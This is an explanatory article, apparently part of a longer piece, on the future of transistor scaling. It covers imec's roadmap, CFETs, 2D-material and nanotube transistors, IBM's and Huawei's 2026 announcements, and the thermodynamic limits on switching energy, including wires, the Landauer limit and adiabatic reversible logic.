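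The gate-all-around transistor replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets, called nanosheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet on all four sides. This again improves the gate's control over the current, and stacking the sheets gives more current from the same area. Designers can also make the sheets wider to carry more current or narrower to save power. Leading manufacturers now mass-produce this type, and imec expects it to last at least until the A10 generation, around 2030.

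The next step, the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), mainly saves area. Until now, the two transistors of a CMOS pair have stood side by side. A CFET stacks one on top of the other, and in an inverter they can share a gate. Always Be Curious reports that Intel's experiments with CFETs shrank logic circuits by 30 to 50 per cent, which would raise density by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Manufacturers can make this change only once, although they can keep improving the CFET.

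imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* describes two ways to build a CFET. In the monolithic version, the manufacturer forms both transistors in one sequence of steps, which requires etching and filling very deep, narrow structures. In the sequential version, the manufacturer patterns the top and bottom transistors separately. The individual steps are easier, but the manufacturer has to repeat some of them and flip the wafer twice. Flipping distorts the wafer and makes it hard to align connections between front and back. imec considers the monolithic version the faster route to production.

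Neither version is ready. At a conference in 2026, imec presented a better way of connecting the bottom transistor from the back of the wafer. It cut the resistance of the path into the transistor from 1,753 to 378 ohm-micrometres and raised the current fivefold. The share of bottom p-type transistors that worked rose from 45 to 85 per cent. This is good progress for a test structure, but a processor with billions of transistors needs almost all of them to work.

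Silicon itself sets the next limit. A shorter channel also has to be thinner, or current will leak through the parts furthest from the gate. imec says that both thickness and length would have to fall below 10 nanometres by A2, around 2041, and that electrons move much less easily in such thin silicon, so the transistor delivers less current when it is on. Two-dimensional (2D) materials, such as molybdenum disulfide, form crystals in layers about 0.7 nanometres thick, and electrons still move fairly easily through a single layer. A channel that thin would let the gate control it even if it were very short.

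### Power from the back of the chip

Until recently, chips received both power and signals from the front. The power passes through 15 or more layers of wiring to reach the transistors, which wastes some of it and takes up space that signal wires could use. Backside power delivery, which manufacturers began to introduce in 2025 and 2026, supplies power from the other side of the silicon. This shortens the path and leaves more room for signals on the front.

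Intel connects its backside power supply to the transistors' contacts. TSMC plans to connect its supply directly to the source and drain, which is harder to do but saves more space. This doesn't change how the transistor works. Not every chip benefits enough to justify the extra steps, so both imec and TSMC treat backside power as optional for nanosheet chips. According to Tom's Hardware, imec seems to consider it necessary for CFETs. In imec's roadmap, some signal wiring also moves to the back from A14 on.

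### What imec's roadmap adds up to

Designers build logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as inverters and NAND gates. All the cells in a set have the same height, and their width is a multiple of the gate pitch, the distance from the middle of one gate to the middle of the next. Multiplying gate pitch by cell height therefore gives a basic unit of area, and dividing the unit for N2 by the unit for a later node shows how much denser logic becomes. Tom's Hardware lists the two lengths for each node:

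| Node | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Area unit (nm²) | Logic density, N2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | today | 48 | 132 | 6,336 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 | 1.22 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 | 1.54 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 | 1.89 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 | 2.36 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 | 3.25 |

From N2 to A3, a cell shrinks by a factor of about 3.25 (6,336 ÷ 1,950), which is about 1.7 doublings of density. If N2 is dated to 2026, this takes twelve years, so density doubles about every seven years, or grows by about 10 per cent a year. At Moore's rate of doubling every two years, it would grow 64-fold in the same time.

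The lower cell height contributes a factor of 2.64 to this gain, and the smaller gate pitch only 1.23. Gate pitch does not shrink between A10 and A5. Stacking n-type and p-type transistors makes much of the height reduction possible, because they no longer need separate strips of silicon. From A10 to A3, density roughly doubles in seven to eight years, so the CFET keeps the already slow growth from slowing further but does not speed it up.

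For the first step, imec's lengths imply a 22 per cent gain in density, which agrees well with TSMC's promise for A14. The starting point is less certain. Intel's current process, 18A, has a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and a cell height of at least 160 nanometres, so its area unit is about a quarter larger than imec's figure for N2. Going from 18A to imec's A3 would be a fourfold gain in density.

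The calculation also covers only logic. Suppose half of a chip's area is logic and half is memory, and the memory cells do not shrink. If the logic shrinks by a factor of 3.25, the chip still takes up 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 3.25 ≈ 65 per cent of its original area, so its density rises by a factor of only about 1.5. This is a pessimistic case, because imec also expects the CFET to help with memory cells.

On the other hand, the calculation leaves out ways to fit more onto a chip without shrinking cells. Designers can pack cells more tightly, for example by using backside power to free some of the wiring. Manufacturers can also place one complete layer of logic on top of another. imec's roadmap includes this under the name CMOS 2.0, a plan to split a chip into layers and make each with the process that suits it best. Two layers of A10 logic would hold 3.1 times as many transistors per square millimetre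 as N2. That is nearly as many as one layer of A3, and it would be available seven or eight years earlier. But the manufacturer would process twice as much silicon, so the cost per transistor would not fall, and roughly twice as much heat would have to escape through the same area.

CMOS 2.0 also moves memory out of the main logic layer. The roadmap puts some of it in the interposer, the piece of silicon under the processor that now mostly carries signals between the processor and separate memory chips. Memory density there would rise from about 40 megabits per square millimetre at N2 to 300 at A2. The interposer's memory bandwidth would rise even more, from 0.01 terabytes per second per square millimetre at A14 to 2 at A2. These gains could help AI chips that spend much of their time waiting for data more than denser logic would.

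Published versions of the roadmap differ slightly on dates. Tom's Hardware gives both 2030 and 2030–31 for A10. Imec gives 2028 for A14, but TSMC will start volume production only late that year, so most A14 chips will come in 2029. Earlier editions put the same nodes several years sooner. If A3 came two years late, the doubling time would be about eight years instead of seven.

The later nodes may also depend on machines that do not exist yet. Manufacturers print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, mostly using machines that can print details as small as 13 nanometres. A newer type, High-NA, can print details as small as 8 nanometres, and Intel installed the first one for commercial use in 2025. A3 might require a third type, Hyper-NA, which so far appears only on roadmaps.

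### Transistors made of 2D materials

The most advanced demonstration of 2D materials so far came in June 2026 from imec, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the EUV machines. They built both n-type and p-type transistors on a 300-millimetre wafer, the size modern factories use. Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML, TSMC and imec bring industry-ready 2D-material transistors closer* (2026) reports a gate pitch of 50 nanometres, close to that of today's best silicon, and channels as short as 28 nanometres. It also reports that 94 per cent of the transistors worked, meaning that each one's highest current was more than 100,000 times its lowest.

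Earlier 2D transistors usually had large contacts because electrons have trouble getting from metal into such a thin layer. These contacts kept the gate pitch large even when the channel was short. In the new process, the researchers reversed the usual order by first making small tungsten contacts in the wafer, then laying the 2D material on top and adding the gate last. Both the n-type and p-type transistors switch off at zero gate voltage, and the p-type ones perform almost as well as the best from laboratories.

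These results are for individual transistors, not circuits. If 94 per cent of transistors work and faults occur at random, only about half of ten-transistor circuits would work. The channels are also several times longer than the 10 nanometres below which silicon has problems, so the demonstration does not yet test the main argument for 2D materials. Each transistor also has a single flat channel, whereas to replace silicon in a CFET, the material would have to form stacked sheets with a gate around each. As of 2024, imec had built stacked n-type transistors of this kind, but no complete CFET.

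Several older problems remain. Good 2D crystals grow at about 1,000 °C, which would damage a partly finished chip. Manufacturers may therefore have to grow them elsewhere and transfer them without tearing a layer less than a nanometre thick. Chipmakers normally adjust silicon's electrical properties by replacing some of its atoms with others, but this does much more damage in a single layer. No one has yet found one 2D material that works best for both n-type and p-type transistors. Semiconductor Today (2026) reports that p-type devices still need more fundamental research than n-type ones.

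imec therefore wants to start with easier jobs. Around A7, 2D transistors could serve as power switches on the back of a chip, where they can be larger and slower. Factories would gain experience with the material before anyone depended on it for fast logic.

Other researchers have built a processor from 2D transistors, but with much larger and slower parts. In April 2025, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai described in *Nature* a 32-bit processor with about 5,900 transistors made of molybdenum disulfide. It runs instructions from RISC-V, an open standard that commercial chips also use. The team ran it at about one kilohertz, around a million times slower than an ordinary processor, and it adds numbers one bit at a time. It uses only n-type transistors, so it lacks the main power-saving feature of CMOS. Thousands of 2D transistors work together in this processor, and imec has made small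 ones on a modern production line, but nobody has yet done both at once.

### Carbon nanotubes

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, rolled into a tube about a nanometre wide. Electrons move through it very easily, and the gate can control the current well because the tube is so thin. Engineers have hoped for more than twenty years to use nanotubes as transistor channels.

Nanotube processors are older than 2D ones. In 2019, a team at MIT built a 16-bit RISC-V processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, with both n-type and p-type devices. In 2024, researchers at Peking University built a small chip for matrix multiplication from about 3,000 nanotube transistors. Blackwell has more than ten million times as many transistors as either chip.

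The main difficulty is making the tubes uniform. About a third of nanotubes conduct like a metal whatever the gate voltage, and one such tube can keep a transistor from switching off. The MIT team dealt with this partly by choosing circuit designs that tolerate some metallic tubes. In 2020, another Peking University group reported purifying nanotubes until fewer than one in a million was metallic, and lining them up at 100 to 200 per micrometre. But a chip with hundreds of billions of transistors, each with several tubes, would still contain a very large number of metallic ones. imec's roadmap goes straight from silicon to 2D materials, with no node for nanotubes.

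### IBM's nanostack

In June 2026, IBM announced what it called the first chip technology below one nanometre. IBM (2026) says the design, called nanostack, fits nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, almost twice as many as its 2-nanometre chip of 2021. The technology's label, "0.7 nanometres", refers to the A7 node, not the width of any part of the chip.

In a nanostack, as in a sequential CFET, the manufacturer bonds two wafers and stacks the transistors. IBM also offsets the upper transistor from the lower one and can use a different channel material in each layer. IBM's claim that this is the first known three-dimensional nanosheet design is doubtful, since imec had already shown working CFETs made of stacked nanosheets in 2024.

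IBM projects that its stacked transistors will offer up to 50 per cent more performance or 70 per cent better energy efficiency than its 2-nanometre technology. The Next Web (2026) notes that a single chip would not get both gains, and that neither figure comes from a finished product. IBM's reported working logic circuit is an inverter, which needs only two transistors. It confirms that the stacked pair switches properly, but nobody has yet shown that billions of these pairs work together.

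IBM reports "40 percent scaling" of SRAM memory. This would be a large step after years of near standstill, but IBM describes the figure both as a smaller footprint and as greater capacity. If each cell took up 40 per cent less space, 67 per cent more cells would fit in the same area, not 40 per cent more.

IBM's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* estimates that an AI chip made this way could do 9,000 trillion operations per second, six times as many as today's popular AI chips. Twice the transistors and 50 per cent more performance from each would make a chip at most three times as fast. The rest of the gain presumably comes from comparing it with chips made on nodes older than 2 nanometres, but IBM gives no breakdown.

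IBM's density figure, nearly twice that of a 2-nanometre chip, closely matches the table's figure for A7 on imec's roadmap. IBM hopes for production in five years at the earliest, or about 2031, two years before imec's date for A7. The announcement therefore makes the roadmap more credible up to A7, but it is no guarantee of faster growth.

### Huawei's "tau scaling"

US export rules keep EUV machines out of China, so Huawei has to improve its chips without being able to print the finest patterns. In May 2026, it proposed that the industry aim to reduce signal delay instead of transistor size. It calls this the tau scaling law, after the Greek letter engineers use for a circuit's time constant, which is its resistance multiplied by its capacitance. Shorter wires reduce both, and so reduce the delay. The aim is reasonable, since Dennard and his colleagues noted in 1974 that wires would not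 speed up as transistors did. But Huawei did not predict in its announcement how fast delay would fall, so the proposal reads more like a design strategy than a law.

The main technique, LogicFolding, splits each part of a processor between two layers of silicon and joins them face to face. Huawei first used it in the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone chip that it launched in September 2026. About 50 million connections, 1.5 micrometres apart, link the two layers, according to TechRadar's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made* (2026). Global Times' *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) reports that, by Huawei's figures, density rose from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, and at similar performance the fast cores use 41 per cent less power, the graphics unit 58 per cent less and the AI unit 66 per cent less. No outside test had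 confirmed these figures at launch.

If the 238 million transistors per square millimetre are spread over two layers of silicon, each layer holds about 119 million on average, fewer than the 155 million of the earlier chip. Huawei has fitted more transistors into the same space in a phone, but it uses about twice as much silicon, so the technique does little to make transistors cheaper.

A laboratory has since cut one of the chips open. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the upper layer holds most of the computing circuits, while the lower one, apparently made with an older process, holds cache memory and input and output circuits. The vertical connections that bring in power and signals take up about 8 per cent of the lower layer's usable area. AMD already sells processors with similarly stacked memory, but Huawei's connections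 are much denser, and each main block of the chip spans both layers. This puts memory right below the circuits that use it, which makes the savings in power plausible. However, logic stacked on memory is easier to cool than logic stacked on logic.

The connections between layers can be placed much closer together. In May 2026, imec (2026) and the equipment maker EV Group joined two wafers with connections 200 nanometres apart, which allows more than 50 times as many connections per square millimetre as in Huawei's chip. Designers could then divide circuits between layers in much smaller pieces.

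Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031. Wccftech puts the target at more than 400 million transistors per square millimetre, about 1.7 times the density of the 2026 chip. At that rate, density doubles about every seven years, as it does on imec's roadmap. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* calculates that AMD's MI450X, an AI chip that stacks a layer of TSMC's N2 on a layer of N3P, would already reach 460 million per square millimetre by Huawei's counting method.

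## Which physical limits would a new switch escape?

Some physical limits apply only to field-effect transistors, some to any switch that works by moving electric charge, and some to any computer that erases information. A new kind of switch could escape the transistor's minimum voltage. Heat would still limit how densely switches can be packed and how fast they can run. Chips would also still need wires between switches, and these probably use at least half of a chip's energy now. Any switch must release a minimum amount of heat when it erases information, but real chips are so far above this minimum that it hardly matters yet.

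### The 60-millivolt limit

When a transistor is off, its channel is an energy barrier whose height the gate voltage sets, and the leakage that ended Dennard scaling consists of electrons with enough thermal energy to cross it. The share of electrons with at least an energy E falls as e^(−E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A gate voltage V can change the barrier by at most qV, where q is the charge of one electron, so at best the leakage current is proportional to e^(qV/kT). Changing it tenfold therefore takes a gate voltage of

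V = (kT/q) × ln 10

At room temperature (300 kelvin), kT/q is about 26 millivolts and ln 10 is about 2.3, so the minimum, which is their product, is about 60 millivolts. At 100 °C, the minimum is 74 millivolts. The formula does not depend on the channel's material, so transistors made of nanotubes or 2D materials have the same limit.

If the current has to be 100,000 times smaller when the transistor is off, the gate voltage has to change by 60 millivolts for each factor of ten, or 0.3 volts in total. The transistor then needs more voltage to carry a useful current. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an estimate that practical circuits need at least 0.5 volts, with 0.2 volts to control leakage and 0.3 volts to deliver enough current. Today's chips use about 0.7 volts. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage,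 so going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would only halve it.

Slower circuits can work at lower voltages. In theory, logic still functions at 36 millivolts, where a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off. But a slow circuit leaks for longer during each operation, and below about 0.2 volts the extra leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves.

A switch that needed only 30 millivolts per factor of ten would reduce the 0.3 volts to 0.15, and steep-slope transistors are designed to achieve this kind of reduction. Cooling also lowers the limit. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the limit is 15 millivolts per factor of ten, and if the supply voltage fell in proportion, switching energy would fall 15-fold. But even an ideal refrigerator needs 2.9 joules of work to remove each joule of heat at that temperature, which reduces the gain to about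 fourfold. Real refrigerators need several times as much work as ideal ones.

### Tunnelling

Electrons can also get through a barrier without enough energy to climb it. For a barrier of height E and width a, the probability of this quantum effect, called tunnelling, is roughly

e^(−2a√(2mE)/ħ)

where m is the electron's mass and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Because the width is in the exponent, tunnelling increases very quickly as the channel gets shorter. For a free electron and a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts (the energy an electron gains from 0.3 volts), the probability is less than one in a trillion at 5 nanometres. At 2 nanometres it is about one in 75,000, slightly higher than the probability of crossing the barrier thermally at room temperature. Electrons in silicon behave as if they were lighter than free ones, so they tunnel through wider barriers.

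Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, calculated that tunnelling becomes important below about 5 nanometres. imec does not expect silicon channels to get shorter than 10 nanometres until around 2041, so tunnelling from source to drain is not what slows the transistor's progress today. Tunnelling would also affect any new switch that uses a thin barrier to hold back electrons.

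### Would another charge-based switch do better?

Zhirnov and colleagues also asked how small, fast and efficient a switch could be if it stored a bit in the position of a single electron. In their model, the electron sits in one of two wells separated by a barrier. The left well could stand for 0 and the right for 1. To flip the switch, a signal either gives the electron enough energy to cross the barrier or lowers the barrier. A field-effect transistor fits this model: its source and drain are the wells, and its channel is the barrier.

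If the barrier is too low, the electron crosses by itself. At a height of kT ln 2, the probability of a thermal crossing is one half, and the electron's position no longer holds any information. This is therefore the lowest possible barrier, and the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics then gives a size and a switching time:

| Quantity | Formula | Value at 300 kelvin |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per flip, E | kT ln 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules |
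| Size | ħ ÷ √(2mE) | 1.5 nanometres |
| Switching time | ħ ÷ E | 0.04 picoseconds |
| Switches per square centimetre | 1 ÷ size² | 4.7 × 10¹³ |
| Heat per square centimetre | switches × energy ÷ time | 3.7 million watts |

With tunnelling included, the model's figure for the heat from a fully packed chip rises to between 5 and 10 million watts per square centimetre. The surface of the sun gives off about 6,000. Zhirnov and colleagues estimated that practical cooling could remove several hundred watts per square centimetre. Nvidia's Blackwell gives off roughly 60, from about 1,000 watts spread over 16 square centimetres. A higher barrier would make the switch smaller, faster and more reliable, but the heat from a fully packed chip would grow with the cube of the barrier's energy.

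Heat would therefore stop progress before size did, and designers would have to choose between density and speed. Zhirnov and colleagues concluded that even an entirely different electron switch might not go much beyond the ultimate limits of CMOS. They found that the switches in the model, at the density and speed then projected for 22-nanometre chips, would give off about as much heat as those chips.

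A real chip can give off the same heat as the model while using far more energy per flip, because the model's switches flip all the time, while only a small fraction of a real chip's switches flip at any moment. The match therefore does not show that transistors were close to the energy limit. A new charge-based switch could still use much less energy than today's transistor, even if it had the same ultimate limit.

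Craig Lent of the University of Notre Dame, who works on single-molecule switches, disputed both the minimum size and the minimum heat. He pointed out that a higher barrier allows a smaller switch, and that chemists had already made two-state molecules smaller than 1.5 nanometres that work at room temperature. He is right about the size, as the table's own formula implies. The 1.5 nanometres is the size of the switch that uses the least energy, not of the smallest possible switch.

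On heat, Zhirnov and Cavin answered in *Comment on 'Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata'* (2007) that changing a barrier means charging a capacitor, and that the circuit's resistance always turns some of the energy into heat. In his published reply, Lent compared this loss to friction, which designers can never remove completely but can keep reducing, perhaps by making the switch slower. The physics of slow charging, described below, supports Lent, though the loss of speed is a serious practical problem.

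Both sides agreed that the theoretical minimum energy per bit does not come from the use of charge. A bit stored in the direction of a magnet also needs two states with a barrier between them, and thermal energy can push it across that barrier too. A magnetic switch can have practical advantages, such as keeping its state without power, but its theoretical minimum energy per bit is no lower. This weakened one of the main reasons to look beyond charge. In 2005, the US semiconductor industry had started the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative to find a replacement for the transistor by about 2020. *Device and Architecture Outlook for Beyond CMOS Switches* lists ways of representing information other than charge as the first of its research directions.

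### The Landauer limit

In 1961, Landauer showed that erasing information always releases heat, whatever the computer is made of. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible input combinations, so once the inputs are gone, nobody can tell from a 0 which of the three it was. Resetting a bit is the simplest case, since it turns two possible states into one. That lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2, so by the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. The reset must therefore release at least kT ln 2 of heat, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) reports that experiments have since confirmed the effect.

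Cooling the computer does not help. The limit falls in proportion to temperature, but even an ideal refrigerator uses exactly as much work as the lower limit saves.

Ho and colleagues collected typical energies for modern chips, which allow a comparison with the limit. A femtojoule (fJ) is 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

| Event | Energy (fJ) | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a CMOS gate | 0.1–100 | 35,000–35 million |
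| One 16-bit floating-point operation | about 150 | 50 million |
| Moving a bit across a chip | 600 | 200 million |
| Moving a bit to another chip | 1,000–10,000 | 350 million–3.5 billion |
| Reading a bit from main memory | about 5,000 | 1.7 billion |

The multiple for a floating-point operation exaggerates the room for improvement, because each operation uses many gates, and most of them erase information. Switches also have to be reliable. According to nanoHUB's *Switching Energy in CMOS Logic*, an error probability of P in the barrier model requires a barrier of kT ln(1/P). Suppose a chip has 100 billion switches that each flip a billion times a second, and we accept one error a year. The barrier then has to be about 63 kT, or 90 times the Landauer limit. Even a gate at the bottom of the table's range uses nearly 400 times that much energy.

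### Why wires use so much energy

Whenever a wire's voltage V changes, the wire charges or discharges, and ½CV² of energy becomes heat, where C is the wire's capacitance. Ho and colleagues put the capacitance at about 2 picofarads per centimetre, and found that it had stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022. Shrinking the wires does not reduce their capacitance per centimetre, because it depends on the ratio of a wire's width to its distance from its neighbours, and both shrink together.

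At 0.7 volts, each change on a wire one millimetre long takes about 49 fJ. Sending a 16-bit number that far requires 16 wires, and on average half of them change, so it uses about 400 fJ. That is more than twice the energy of the floating-point operation itself. Transistors use less energy as they shrink, but the total length of wire keeps growing, and a modern chip contains kilometres of it. Researchers found in 2004 that wires used about half of a processor's switching energy, and Ho and colleagues think the share has probably grown since.

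Chipmakers have few ways to reduce a wire's capacitance. Better insulation between wires could lower it by a factor of four at most, and many of the insulators that would lower it most are too brittle to survive manufacturing. Thinner wires have more resistance, which delays signals. Moving wires further apart makes the chip larger, so signals have further to travel.

A new switch would reduce the energy used to charge the wires if it worked at a lower voltage, since halving the voltage cuts that energy to a quarter. It would also help if it were small enough to shorten the wires, or if it sent signals without charging a wire. Otherwise, the wires would use just as much energy, however efficient the switch.

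The problem is even worse for memory. At 5,000 fJ per bit, reading an 8-bit weight takes 40,000 fJ, more than a hundred times the energy of the two operations a chip does with that weight when serving a single user.

### How efficient could CMOS become?

Ho and colleagues combined the energy of switches and wires to estimate the highest efficiency that CMOS could ever reach:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

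They left out leakage because modern transistors leak so little that it would make almost no difference. For the other quantities, they chose these ranges for a 4-bit operation:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wires per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre |
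| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The figure of 30 switches comes from a 4-bit multiplier, which needs roughly 300 transistors and switches about a tenth of them in each operation. The figure of 3,000 leaves room for control circuits. The wire length was set at five times the gate pitch, which was varied from 2.5 to 38 nanometres.

They then drew many random combinations of values from these ranges and calculated the efficiency for each. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so roughly two thirds of the results should lie between 9 × 10¹⁴ and 2.4 × 10¹⁶.

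To compare this with the H100, Ho and colleagues assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The ceiling for 16-bit operations is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, about 200 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². In a summary of their work, they give a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

Newer chips are closer to the ceiling. Blackwell Ultra can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. If it draws 1,000 to 1,400 watts, the ceiling is 120 to 160 times its efficiency. If AI chips kept improving by 29 to 40 per cent a year, as they have been, they would reach the ceiling in 15 to 19 years. For 4-bit operations, though, the ceiling is still 300 to 450 times the chip's efficiency. This gap is larger because the model assumes that 4-bit operations are 16 times as efficient as 16-bit ones, but on this chip they are only about six times as fast.

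On current plans, the remaining room is smaller than these figures imply. imec's roadmap has a gate pitch of 39 nanometres in 2038, slightly worse than the most pessimistic value in the model. With a pitch of 38 nanometres, 0.6 volts, today's capacitance and 300 wires per operation (the middle of the range), the wires alone would limit the chip to about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ 4-bit operations per joule, only about 20 times what Blackwell Ultra achieves. The rest of the gain depends mostly on lower voltages and much smaller transistors. A switch that worked at 0.2 volts instead of 0.6 would by itself cut the wires' energy use to a ninth.

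By contrast, a more efficient switch at the same voltage would gain little. At the midpoint of each range, switches and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, so even a switch that used no energy would only double the efficiency. The model also mainly covers the short wires inside an arithmetic unit, and real chips use much more energy moving data to and from memory.

The analysis by Ho and colleagues excludes light signals between circuits, computing inside memory, and circuits that recover their energy. Any of these could in principle exceed the ceiling.

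### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer erases information. A reversible gate erases none, because its inputs can be worked out from its outputs. For example, the Toffoli gate has three inputs. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third input starts as 0, the third output is the AND of the first two, so the gate computes AND without erasing information.

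A long calculation made of such gates leaves many intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat after all. Charles Bennett solved this problem in 1973. Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* explains his scheme, in which the computer finishes the calculation, copies the answer and then runs every step backwards until the intermediate results are gone.

Making a computation reversible takes extra time and memory. Demaine and colleagues give the example of a standard method for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places on a map. With 1,000 places, the fully reversible version needs on the order of 1,000 times as much memory. For the same problem, they also describe another method that is only partly reversible. It erases about a thousandth as many bits as its ordinary version and needs roughly the same time and memory.

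Today's chips are so far above the Landauer limit that avoiding erasure would not save much by itself. The practical attraction of reversible computing is that it can recover the much larger energy that ordinary circuits lose when they charge and discharge their wires and gates. An ordinary circuit connects a capacitor directly to the full supply voltage, and loses ½CV² however low the resistance is. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, explain how adiabatic circuits avoid most of this loss by raising the voltage gradually. If the rise takes a time T, the current is CV/T, and a resistance R turns this much energy into heat:

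(CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV²

When the voltage rises gradually over a time T, the circuit loses 2RC/T times the ordinary loss, where RC is the circuit's natural delay. If T is 20 times RC, the circuit loses a tenth as much energy. When the voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the supply. To take the charge back without a sudden loss, the circuit must still have a record of where it put the charge, so the logic must be reversible.

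The method works with ordinary transistors, so getting around the Landauer limit doesn't require a new switch. But a switch with lower resistance or capacitance would make the method faster.

The main drawback is lower speed. A chip that runs half as fast uses half as much energy per operation and a quarter as much power. Two such chips do the work of one at full speed for half the power, but the buyer has to pay for both. For AI chips, the second chip currently costs far more than the electricity it saves. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity in five years, so a buyer would spend another $30,000 to save $1,500. This comparison no longer settles the choice if a data centre cannot get more electricity at any price.

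Adiabatic circuits also need more transistors. In the design that Łukowski and colleagues simulated, the simplest gate has six, compared with two in an ordinary inverter, and the power supply must deliver four rising and falling voltages in a fixed sequence. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for converting ordinary circuits into reversible ones, also lists extra wiring and area among the drawbacks.

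In these simulations, the simplest adiabatic gate used up to 5.2 times less energy than an ordinary one, at 100 megahertz. An adiabatic circuit that compares two 4-bit numbers used at most 2.1 times less, at 500 megahertz. Both figures assume that every ordinary gate switches in every clock cycle, as adiabatic gates do. In a typical chip only about a tenth of the gates do, and the simplest ordinary gate would then use about half as much energy as the adiabatic one. The matrix units of an AI chip are probably busier, so they would suit adiabatic logic better.

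The gains also leave out the energy that the power supply uses. The oscillator that Łukowski and colleagues designed can drive about 1,000 gates without much distortion. When it drives that many, it uses about 0.27 fJ per gate in each cycle, compared with only about 0.1 fJ for the simplest gate at its most favourable setting.

The power supply has been a problem in real chips too. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that built adiabatic test chips. Many of the test chips worked as expected, but none led to a commercially useful chip. He blames energy losses in the inductors, the coils that store the energy between cycles.

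The best-known recent test chip is Ice River, from the London company Vaire Computing. It combines reversible logic with an energy-recovering supply on the same chip. In a 2025 test, it used about 30 per cent less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that an ordinary circuit would have used 1.41 times as much energy as the chip's adder (consistent with the 30 per cent) and 1.77 times as much as a simple array of capacitors. Simulations had predicted a factor of two.

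Vaire ran the test itself, and the chip is far from a processor. eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy* reports that Vaire made the chip with a 22-nanometre process and that it contains only simple adders and shift registers, which pass bits along a chain. FirstPrinciples reports that the company plans to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. A second test chip is supposed to have better logic, but the articles listed on Vaire's website included no results from it as of 21 September 2026.

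DeBenedictis proposes to replace the coils with superconducting inductors, which store more energy in the same area and lose much less of it. He calculates that one layer of them would be enough for a chip that controls a quantum computer and gives off less than a fifth of a watt. An AI chip like Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers.

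## Could another room-temperature electronic switch replace the transistor?

No other electronic switch that works at room temperature is close to replacing the transistor. Several candidates turn on over a much smaller voltage range than a transistor does, but those with the smallest range carry too little current, give too weak an output or wear out. The candidate easiest to manufacture offers the smallest improvement.

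All of them are meant to lower the supply voltage, which will hardly fall if chips keep using ordinary transistors. *Beyond the Silicon Plateau* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry roadmap's projection of just below 0.7 volts in 2028, about the same as today.

The steep-slope transistors introduced earlier, tunnel transistors and negative-capacitance transistors, are modified field-effect transistors. Magnetic devices and mechanical relays are new switches in the strict sense, because they hold their state in a magnetisation or in the position of a moving part.

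### Tunnel transistors

A tunnel transistor gets around the 60-millivolt limit by filtering out the high-energy electrons that would otherwise climb the barrier. Electrons in a solid can only have energies within certain bands. In a tunnel transistor, the current starts in the source's valence band, which bound electrons occupy. Above the top of this band is a gap of energies that no electron can have. When the transistor is off, the channel's conduction band, which free electrons occupy, lies above the top of the valence band, so the channel has no states at the right energy for the source's electrons to tunnel into. A gate voltage lowers the conduction band until the two bands overlap, and electrons tunnel from one to the other.

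The same gate voltage strengthens the electric field at the junction, which thins the barrier and makes tunnelling easier. In theory, the overlap of the bands alone could switch the current on with almost no change in voltage. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update Beyond CMOS* (2023) reports that in more realistic simulations, each tenfold increase in current typically takes 20 to 30 millivolts.

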